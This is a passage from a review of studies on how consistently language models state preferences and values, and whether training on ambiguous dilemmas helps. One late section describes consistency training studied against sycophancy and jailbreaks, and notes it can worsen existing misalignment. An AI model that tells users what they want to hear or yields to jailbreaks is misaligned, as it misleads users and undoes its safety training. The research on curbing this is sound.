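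In *Incoherent by Design?*, a much smaller study, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) make the strongest claim of inconsistency, reporting contradiction rates of up to 78%. They wrote four moral scenarios, framed each one in terms of duties, then consequences, then virtues, and wrote three variants of each framing. They gave all 36 prompts to Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. With help from Gemini, they translated the answers into statements in modal logic, which has symbols for what is obligatory and what is permissible. They then checked each pair of answers within a framing for contradictions.

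The 78% figure comes from 7 of 9 pairs in one scenario under one framing. Across the whole study, the tables imply 19 contradictions in 108 pairs, or about 18%. Each model apparently answered each variant only once, so the study can't separate the effect of the wording from chance.

The variants also differ in more than wording. In the scenario behind the 78%, a mother with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband. One prompt is whether it is right to lie to her, and another is whether it is right to tell her the truth. A model can answer yes to the first and no to the second without contradicting itself. Nokhiz and colleagues also work through a contradiction between two answers. In one, the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and in the other, it depends on weighing honesty against harm. The answers differ, but few readers would call them contradictory.

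### Asking for the same preference in dollars

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) changed the question to a format that allows an exact check of consistency. A model reads a description of what a person wants, then estimates in dollars how much that person values flights, apartments or hotel rooms.

Suppose that room A costs 200 dollars and room B costs 300. The model says that the person would pay at most 250 dollars for A and 380 for B. Room A is then worth 50 dollars more than its price and room B 80 dollars more, so B is the better offer by 30 dollars. The researchers also ask how much B's price would have to change to make the two offers equally attractive. A consistent model should answer "plus 30". In general,

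$$Y(A,B) = [Y(B) - q] - [Y(A) - p]$$

where $Y(A)$ and $Y(B)$ are the most the person would pay, $p$ and $q$ are the prices, and $Y(A,B)$ is the answer to the direct question. If the model answered "minus 20", the two formats would recommend different rooms.

Ford and colleagues tested six models: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3.6 27B, GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. They asked each question 15 times and compared the averages, so random variation between answers mostly cancels out. They ran 48 checks on each model across the two formats, and a check failed if the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. Failure rates ranged from 41.7% (Qwen) to 87.5% (Llama). Clear reversals, where each format favoured a different offer, were much rarer, at 2.1% to 12.5%.

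A second check used only direct questions. It compared the dollar answer for A and B with the sum of the answers for A and M and for M and B, where M is an offer between A and B. This is a cycle test that uses dollar amounts. Failure rates ranged from 6.2% to 68.8%, and at most 4.2% of these checks produced a reversal.

Counting failures is misleading here as well. Qwen had the fewest in both checks, but on hotels its answers were the furthest from any consistent set of values, with a typical error of 45% of the price. Its failure count was most likely low because its answers varied more between attempts, which would widen the confidence intervals and make failures harder to detect. The errors for flights and apartments were much smaller, at 1.6% to 6.1% for all models.

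Ford and colleagues' results show that developers shouldn't mix the two formats as if they measured the same thing. But the study had no human participants, and people's stated willingness to pay also depends on how an interviewer asks, so the results don't show that the models are less consistent than the people whose preferences they estimate.

### What inconsistent judges do to training labels

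When a language model labels preference pairs, its inconsistencies end up in the training data. *LFQA-HP-1M*, a study of preferences between long answers to questions, found cycle rates of 4.7% to 15.3% among language models acting as judges. If every comparison were equally reliable, a judge with a single ranking would produce the lowest rate by following that ranking 95% of the time and the highest by following it 81% of the time. The cycles alone are therefore not evidence of anything worse than ordinary noise.

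Cycles are also among the less harmful errors, because they waste labeling effort but don't teach the model a false ranking. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each response is chosen once and rejected once, so the three gradients cancel exactly at the start of DPO training. A reward model's lowest possible average loss on the three pairs is 0.69, which it reaches by scoring the responses equally.

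Wrong labels that form no cycle teach the model a consistent but wrong ranking, and they are more common than those that form one. If a judge is right 81% of the time on every pair, 47% of triples contain at least one wrong label, but only 15% form a cycle. Whatever the judge's accuracy, as long as it is the same for every pair, cycles make up at most a third of the triples with a wrong label, so removing every cycle leaves at least two-thirds of those triples in the data. A dataset with only one pair per prompt cannot contain any cycles.

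Collecting several votes per pair helps distinguish random noise from preferences that are actually cyclic. If each of a judge's votes agrees with a single ranking 60% of the time, taking the majority of 101 votes on each pair reduces the cycle rate from 24% to about 2%. If the judge instead prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, the same procedure raises the rate from 37% to nearly 100%.

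A cheaper remedy is to ask the judge about each pair twice, with the options swapped, and keep only the pairs for which it picks the same option both times. This removes much of the position bias, but it also removes hard pairs. Suppose that a judge has no position bias and that each answer is independently right 90% of the time on easy pairs and 60% of the time on hard ones. It picks the same option twice on 82% of the easy pairs, and 99% of those labels are right. It does so on only 52% of the hard pairs, and 31% of those labels are wrong. Filtering therefore leaves fewer hard pairs, and their labels are the least reliable in the collection, which puts hard pairs at a disadvantage in any comparison with easy ones.

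### When inconsistency is not a fault

A preference should change when something relevant changes. In pair D, a model might advise a user with no other savings to clear the debt and a user with a large emergency fund to invest. A test that treated the two prompts as equivalent would count this as a contradiction. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether it is a fault for a model to rank moral principles differently as the violations become less severe. Someone could reasonably rank physical harm first when a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, but lower when a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler.

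A developer may also want variation. Moore and colleagues give the example of a model that simulates the users of a social network, where identical answers would defeat the purpose. If people split evenly on pair D, a model that reproduces that split will look as inconsistent as one that answers at random. Wasson and colleagues suggest that the right standard depends on the use, because a model that serves many kinds of people may need several moral rankings, while one that applies a fixed protocol in a high-stakes setting may need to follow a single ranking firmly.

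Even a judge that perfectly predicts the majority's choice can produce cycles, for example if raters divide equally among the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each rater is consistent and each label is correct, but the usual reward model, which gives each response a single score, cannot fit all the labels.

A preference that changes when the options are reordered is the clearest sign of inconsistency, because the order is unrelated to the user or the request. A preference that changes when the question is paraphrased is slightly weaker evidence, since new wording can shift the meaning, as it did in the dementia scenario. Researchers who use paraphrases therefore need to check, as Moore and colleagues did with human annotators, that people read the versions as the same question.

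## Does training on ambiguous cases make a model more consistent?

No published study appears to have tested this directly by training one copy of a model on ambiguous cases and another on the same number of clear ones, then comparing how often each contradicts itself. The closest studies suggest that the labels matter more than the ambiguity. Dilemmas can teach a model to apply a rule reliably if every label follows that rule. But people's labels on ambiguous cases often conflict, and a model trained on them could contradict itself or become more certain than people are.

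### Why it might work, and why it might backfire

The argument for training on ambiguous cases is that easy ones don't show a model how to weigh one value against another. Suppose a model gives safety a weight of 1.2 and profit a weight of 1 when a question is worded one way, and the reverse when it is worded another. In an easy pair, one response is better by 2 on both features. The reward difference is 4.4 under either wording, so the model picks the better response 99% of the time. Training on such pairs does almost nothing to make the model use the same weights for both wordings.

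In a trade-off where one response is better by 2 on safety and worse by 2 on profit, the same model picks the safer response 60% of the time under the first wording and 40% under the second. If the training data contains labelled trade-offs in both wordings, with the same split of labels, the model can fit them well only by using the same weights on safety and profit in both. Training on labelled trade-offs should therefore remove contradictions that easy pairs don't reveal.

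The rival view starts with how the labels are produced. Suppose that 100 similar dilemmas set honesty against kindness, and that 60% of raters would put honesty first in each. With one rater per dilemma, about 60 labels will favour honesty and 40 kindness. A model that learns the general pattern will predict a 60% preference for honesty in every dilemma. But a model that memorises the data will firmly favour honesty in about 60 dilemmas and kindness in the rest, with no principle behind the difference.

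A majority vote among many raters would make all 100 labels favour honesty. The model would then be consistent, but its answers would not reflect the 60 to 40 split among people on the question.

### Dilemmas whose labels follow one rule

In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) removed the conflict from the labels. They used GPT-4o to write 12,000 dilemmas, 4,000 for each pair drawn from honesty, justice and autonomy. In one, a teenager has to decide whether to tell their parents that a younger sibling has been lying about homework. Neither option is right until someone says which value comes first, so Agarwal and Choudhury chose a rule for each pair, such as honesty before justice, and labelled every dilemma by it.

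In one experiment, Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mostly picked whichever option came first before training. After SFT or DPO on 3,200 dilemmas per rule, they followed the rule in more than 98% of cases and no longer showed the position bias. Training on value conflicts can evidently remove at least one kind of inconsistency.

The improvement may have little to do with ambiguity, though. Thousands of multiple-choice questions with clear answers might also have taught these small models to read both options. And the dilemmas stop being ambiguous once a rule decides them, because a model then only has to recognise which value GPT-4o wrote each option to express.

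Consistency within each pair of values doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking of all three either. The three rules in this study put honesty before justice, justice before autonomy, and autonomy before honesty, which forms a cycle. A single model could learn all three rules perfectly and still have no consistent ranking of the values.

If training on labelled dilemmas determines how much weight a model gives each value, then a model that learns to put honesty over justice and justice over autonomy should also put honesty over autonomy. Agarwal and Choudhury tested this with task vectors, which are the differences between a model's parameters before and after training. They removed the part of each vector that reflected general instruction-following. When they subtracted the rest, the model's preference reversed, for example from honesty over justice to justice over honesty. But combining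 the vectors for the first two preferences didn't reliably produce the third.

The vectors were nearly at right angles, which suggests why. Suppose a model stored each value as its own direction, $a$, $b$ and $c$, all of the same length and at right angles to one another. The two task vectors would then be $a-b$ and $b-c$, and their sum would be $a-c$, the missing preference. The cosine of the angle between them would be

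$$\frac{(a-b)\cdot(b-c)}{\|a-b\|\,\|b-c\|} = \frac{-\|b\|^2}{2\|b\|^2} = -\frac{1}{2}$$

which is an angle of 120 degrees. An angle near 90 degrees fits better with two separate habits than with one scale of values. Adding and subtracting parameters is a crude test, however, and a model trained on both sets of dilemmas at once might still learn to connect them.

A larger model showed a coherent order without this training. In English, GPT-5 mini chose honesty over justice in 57% of dilemmas, justice over autonomy in 70% and honesty over autonomy in 70%. These averages fit a single ranking, although they could hide contradictions between individual dilemmas. When the prompt included a rule putting honesty above justice, the share of choices favoring honesty rose from 57% to 86% in English but fell from 65% to 62% in Hindi.

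### What ordinary alignment does to stated values

Nair and Wang (2026), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, measured whether a model's values stay the same when it writes longer answers. They compared base models with aligned versions of the same models. The publishers had aligned these models in their usual way, mostly with DPO, on data that nobody had selected for ambiguity. The study therefore provides a useful baseline for how much consistency ordinary training brings.

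For short answers, each model chose between two actions in everyday dilemmas. Nair and Wang scored 301 values with TrueSkill, a rating system for team games, so a value's score rose when the model chose the action that value supported. For long answers, each model wrote ten arguments, starting with those it judged most important, and a value scored higher the earlier it appeared.

Short and long answers to the same dilemma could differ considerably. In one dilemma, a computer technician finds illegal content on a client's machine. In its short answers, the aligned Llama 3 8B protected the client's privacy by choosing not to report them, but in its long answers it often gave several arguments for reporting before it mentioned privacy.

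The table gives correlations between the value scores, where 1 means perfect agreement. The last two columns compare long answers with other long answers from the same model.

| Model | Short and long: base | Short and long: aligned | Long and long: base | Long and long: aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
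| Qwen2 72B | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

Alignment raised the agreement between short and long answers for all four models, but most of the gains are small, and some may only reflect less random variation. If a model's long answers barely agree with each other, they can't agree closely with its short ones. The standard correction divides a correlation by the square root of the noisy measure's agreement with itself. For Llama 3 70B, this gives $0.26/\sqrt{0.15} \approx 0.67$ before alignment and $0.30/\sqrt{0.48} \approx 0.43$ after it. On this rough calculation, which treats the short answers as free of noise, alignment made the model's long answers more consistent with each other but lowered their corrected agreement with its short answers. The corrected figure for Qwen2 72B rises only slightly, from 0.56 to 0.61. Only Llama 3 8B still shows a large gain after the correction.

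Nair and Wang also varied the number of arguments and used a second set of questions, on contentious topics such as crime and automation. Alignment made answers of different lengths agree better on everyday dilemmas, but on the contentious topics agreement was generally lower and alignment didn't reliably help. Ordinary preference training therefore seems to improve consistency least on questions where people disagree most. Training on ambiguous cases could help there, but we would also expect this result if such cases are simply hard to learn from.

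### Training on the disagreement itself

Developers can train a model to reproduce how people split on a question instead of choosing one answer as correct. Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on dilemmas and on personal stories from an online forum, then compared the models' answer probabilities with people's votes.

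Fine-tuning brought the models' answers closer to people's, though not always by much. On the stories, Llama's cross-entropy loss fell from 0.85 to 0.60, but Mistral's fell only from 0.670 to 0.665. On the dilemmas, Zephyr and Mistral both ended at about 0.70, no better than the 0.69 a model would score by answering 50:50 to everything. Much of their improvement could therefore come from being less confident, even if they learned nothing about the dilemmas. Senthilkumar and colleagues didn't measure whether the models contradicted themselves less.

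A request can also be ambiguous because it has several readings. A good answer can then cover them all, so the labels no longer conflict. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained Qwen3 4B to list each reading with its own answer. In "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", for example, the budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers.

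Saparina and Lapata used reinforcement learning with two rewards. On ambiguous requests, the reward was recall, the share of valid answers that the model listed. On clear requests, it was precision, the share of listed answers that were valid, so inventing extra interpretations lowered the reward. Most examples in the original data were clear, but Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous ones until there were three for every clear one.

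The table shows, in per cent, how often the model found every valid answer to an ambiguous request and its precision on clear requests. The model wrote database queries in one task and answered questions about a passage in the other.

| Training | Queries: all answers found | Passages: all answers found | Unfamiliar databases: all answers found | Queries: precision on clear requests | Passages: precision on clear requests |
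|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, instructions only | 3.8 | 45.5 | 9.3 | 18.8 | 40.6 |
| SFT | 58.8 | 20.3 | 9.1 | 74.7 | 70.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 61.0 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 40.7 |

After reinforcement learning, the model found far more of the valid answers, even on databases unlike those in training. But on the passages, about three in five of its answers to clear questions were wrong or unnecessary, no better than before training.

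The large share of ambiguous examples can't explain this success by itself. The SFT model for the passages also trained on more ambiguous questions than clear ones, yet it learned to commit to one answer and found all the valid ones only 20% of the time. The reward for covering several readings probably mattered more. Saparina and Lapata's main experiments keep the ratio at three to one, so they don't show what a different mix would do. They also measure how many readings the model covers, but not whether it gives the same list when someone rewords the request.

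### Conflicting labels in practice

Raters sometimes give different scores to exactly the same response. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined such cases in PRISM, a collection of human ratings, and attributed 57% of them to "non-attitudes", where the content gave the rater no basis for a stable preference. In another 32%, raters seemed to construct their preferences on the spot because there was more than one legitimate way to judge the response. One person rated a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 once and 54 another time.

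When the content involved values, most inconsistencies were of this constructed kind. The percentages imply only about 44 cases, and sorting them takes judgement. Still, the cases support the rival view's premise that one person's labels on value conflicts can contradict each other.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how a large preference dataset was built, also says that cyclic preferences occur mainly among subjective and controversial items. The developers respond by collecting more labels for such items. They repeatedly train a reward model, test it on pairs that people have verified, and look for new pairs similar to those it got wrong or was unsure about. This is close to training on ambiguous cases, but it also targets ordinary mistakes, so any benefit wouldn't show that the ambiguous cases were responsible.

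Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, found a similar difference between objective tasks, such as deciding which event came first, and tasks that are partly a matter of taste, such as deciding which summary is more coherent. They tested ten models on these two tasks and on comparing documents by relevance. When the options were swapped, DeepSeek's chat model gave the same verdict on 92% of event pairs and 73% of summary pairs.

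### Can a model learn a 60:40 split?

A model could avoid both contradiction and false certainty by learning how people's preferences split on ambiguous cases. Two theoretical papers suggest that this is harder than learning a single answer.

Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, use "ambiguous" for any point in a text where several next tokens are plausible, such as "mat", "floor" or "couch" after "the cat sat on the". They analyse a model's last layer, which turns an internal vector of size $h$ into probabilities over a vocabulary of $d$ tokens. If $k$ tokens are equally likely, the number of contexts that the layer can store is roughly proportional to

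$$\frac{hd}{k}$$

so a context with two possible continuations takes about twice the capacity of a context with one. The early phase of learning is also $k$ times slower, because each correct token appears less often. Finally, the model sees only one sampled token at a time, which leaves some error however long it trains. That error is proportional to $(k-1)/k$. It is zero for one continuation, and already half its maximum for two.

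These results concern the accuracy of a model's probabilities, but a model can be inaccurate and still consistent. The problem is also mildest for a dilemma with two answers, such as "clear the debt" and "invest", and would be far worse with thousands of equally likely continuations. Still, the theory suggests that a model needs more examples to learn that 60% of people prefer honesty than to learn that people always prefer it.

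*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that preference training can distort probabilities even when every label is truthful. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict what happens when a robot arm pushes a cube. They then trained this initially accurate model on comparisons in which a judge saw the true outcome and chose whichever of two descriptions was closer to it. This second round of training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in simulations of the same push.

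A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose a cube ends up on the left half the time and on the right half the time, but never in the middle, and the outcome closer to the cube's actual position wins each comparison. "Left" beats "right" half the time. "Middle" beats "left" whenever the cube went right, so it also wins half the time, and the same holds for "middle" against "right". Since all three outcomes win half their comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model gives them equal scores, and a model that fits those scores assigns a one-third probability to the middle, where the cube never ends up.

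More comparisons don't help, because the training loss favours this answer. Shi and colleagues calculated the answer in advance, and their calculation predicted where the model ended up. Training on the same comparisons with a different loss, which accounted for the judge's rule, kept the misplaced probability at or below 1.4 points. But using that loss requires knowing how the judge decides, and developers rarely know this about human raters.

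The same thing could happen with advice. Suppose half of raters want the user in the savings example to put all the money towards the debt, half want it all invested, and each rater prefers whichever response is closer to their own view. A response that recommends splitting the money would win half its comparisons, although it is nobody's first choice. The trained model might then recommend it a third of the time. That would misrepresent the raters' first choices, but it could be decent advice. The distortion disappears when there are only two options, because each option wins as often as raters favour it. The result therefore matters more for open-ended answers than for yes-or-no dilemmas.

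### Too sure where people disagree

Existing models have trouble reproducing disagreement. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 moral dilemmas from an online forum, with about 32 human verdicts for each. They asked ten models for as many verdicts as people had given, and compared the shares of human and model verdicts that found the behaviour acceptable.

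The models' verdicts were close to people's when nearly everyone agreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, the GPT models' verdict shares differed from people's by 0.34 on average. When people split evenly, a model that gave the same verdict 84% of the time would be that far off. Combining all ten models reduced the difference only to about 0.3. The models' reasons also drew on a narrower range of values. Their ten most common values made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people's ten most common.

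Russo and colleagues then added values to the prompt, sampled according to how often people raise them on the same topic. They report that this improved alignment with people by 64%. The models could evidently produce a wider range of judgements without further training. But the study doesn't show what made them too sure. The models may have been trained on majority verdicts about dilemmas, or on hardly any dilemmas.

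Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about which kind of training matters in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* They had models of 8 to 671 billion parameters predict how people would split when judging hate speech, emotions and the quality of chatbot answers. They compared models trained with RLVR, where a program checks each answer, with models that shared the same base model but were trained on human preferences.

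The RLVR models predicted the split more accurately in 62% of comparisons on randomly chosen items, but in only 18% on items where at least a third of raters were in the minority. Asking the other models to reason step by step improved their predictions on these same items in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

Tasks with a single right answer may therefore teach a model to look for one where none exists. This partly supports training on ambiguous cases, since training only on clear ones seems to leave out knowledge of how people disagree. But a model could acquire that knowledge and still change its own answer when the question is reworded.

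### Training for consistency directly

Developers can also train a model to be more consistent without adding ambiguous cases. Liu and colleagues clean the labels with a method called REPAIR, which estimates the ranking that best fits a set of noisy comparisons and uses it to generate a larger set with no contradictions. They report that models trained on this data were more consistent and agreed with people about as well as before. The models also worked better inside sorting algorithms, which rely on consistent comparisons.

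This result fits the rival view's claim that contradictory labels do harm, but doesn't prove it, because REPAIR also adds data, which may have helped by itself. The method also makes disputed questions look settled. If 55% of raters prefer A to B, the ranking puts A first, and so does every new label. If raters divide equally among three rankings that form a cycle, no ranking fits the data best, and the method has to pick one more or less arbitrarily.

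Liu and colleagues count a group of five items as consistent if the model's ten pairwise comparisons contain no cycle. Of the 1,024 possible patterns of choices, 120 contain no cycle, so random choices would pass about 12% of the time. Gemma 2 9B passed 95% of the time on summaries when it answered directly, but only 74% when it reasoned first. They suspect that the model applies a different standard to each comparison when it reasons. Training on labelled dilemmas might correct this kind of inconsistency. But as with cycle tests generally, a model can also score higher by being more decisive.

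Another approach makes the model copy itself. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers a plain prompt. Developers then add something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the user's own guess, and train the model to give its original answer anyway. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes the loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{x'} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x')$$

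where $y$ is the original answer and the sum runs over the altered prompts $x'$. A related method, activation consistency training, matches the model's internal activations on the two prompts instead of its words.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) tested both methods against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally. BCT protected better against jailbreaks, while activation training had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests.

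These consistency training methods need no human labels and no dilemmas, so they are a demanding baseline for any proposal to improve consistency by training on ambiguous cases. They can also spread a model's faults, because they use the model's own answer as the training target. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* cites Africa and Mani (2026), who found that consistency training can worsen a model's existing misalignment.

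On disputed questions, the effect of training depends largely on how developers sample the answer. Suppose a model recommends clearing the debt 60% of the time. If developers sample one answer and use it for every altered version of the question, they train the model to be certain of whichever answer they happened to draw. If they sample a new answer for each version, they train it to keep its 60:40 split under every wording. Self-consistency preference optimization, which rewards a model's most common answer, would also push it towards certainty.

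### Is a consistent answer the right target?

A model that reproduces a 55:45 split under every wording will give two users different answers about half the time. That isn't acceptable in some settings, such as when two customers ask the same bank about its lending policy. In such cases, someone with the authority to choose the rule has already chosen it, and the model only needs to follow it. Agarwal and Choudhury's results are encouraging because small models learned a fixed rule almost perfectly, and a change to the parameters could reverse the rule without retraining.

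Without such a rule, forcing a model to give a single answer means taking a side. Chawla and colleagues warn that training that treats a model's preferences as one function may average over several coherent rankings, each of which some users would endorse. A model could instead set out the main positions, as Saparina and Lapata's model does with the possible interpretations of a request, or ask for the fact that would settle the question.

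Sometimes the right answer is that the available information doesn't settle the question. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a list of someone's preferences and asked about a comparison that the list left open. The models almost never chose "can't decide", even when the prompt contained only the relevant list and stated it in everyday language. Training on labelled dilemmas could make this worse if every example has one option marked as better.
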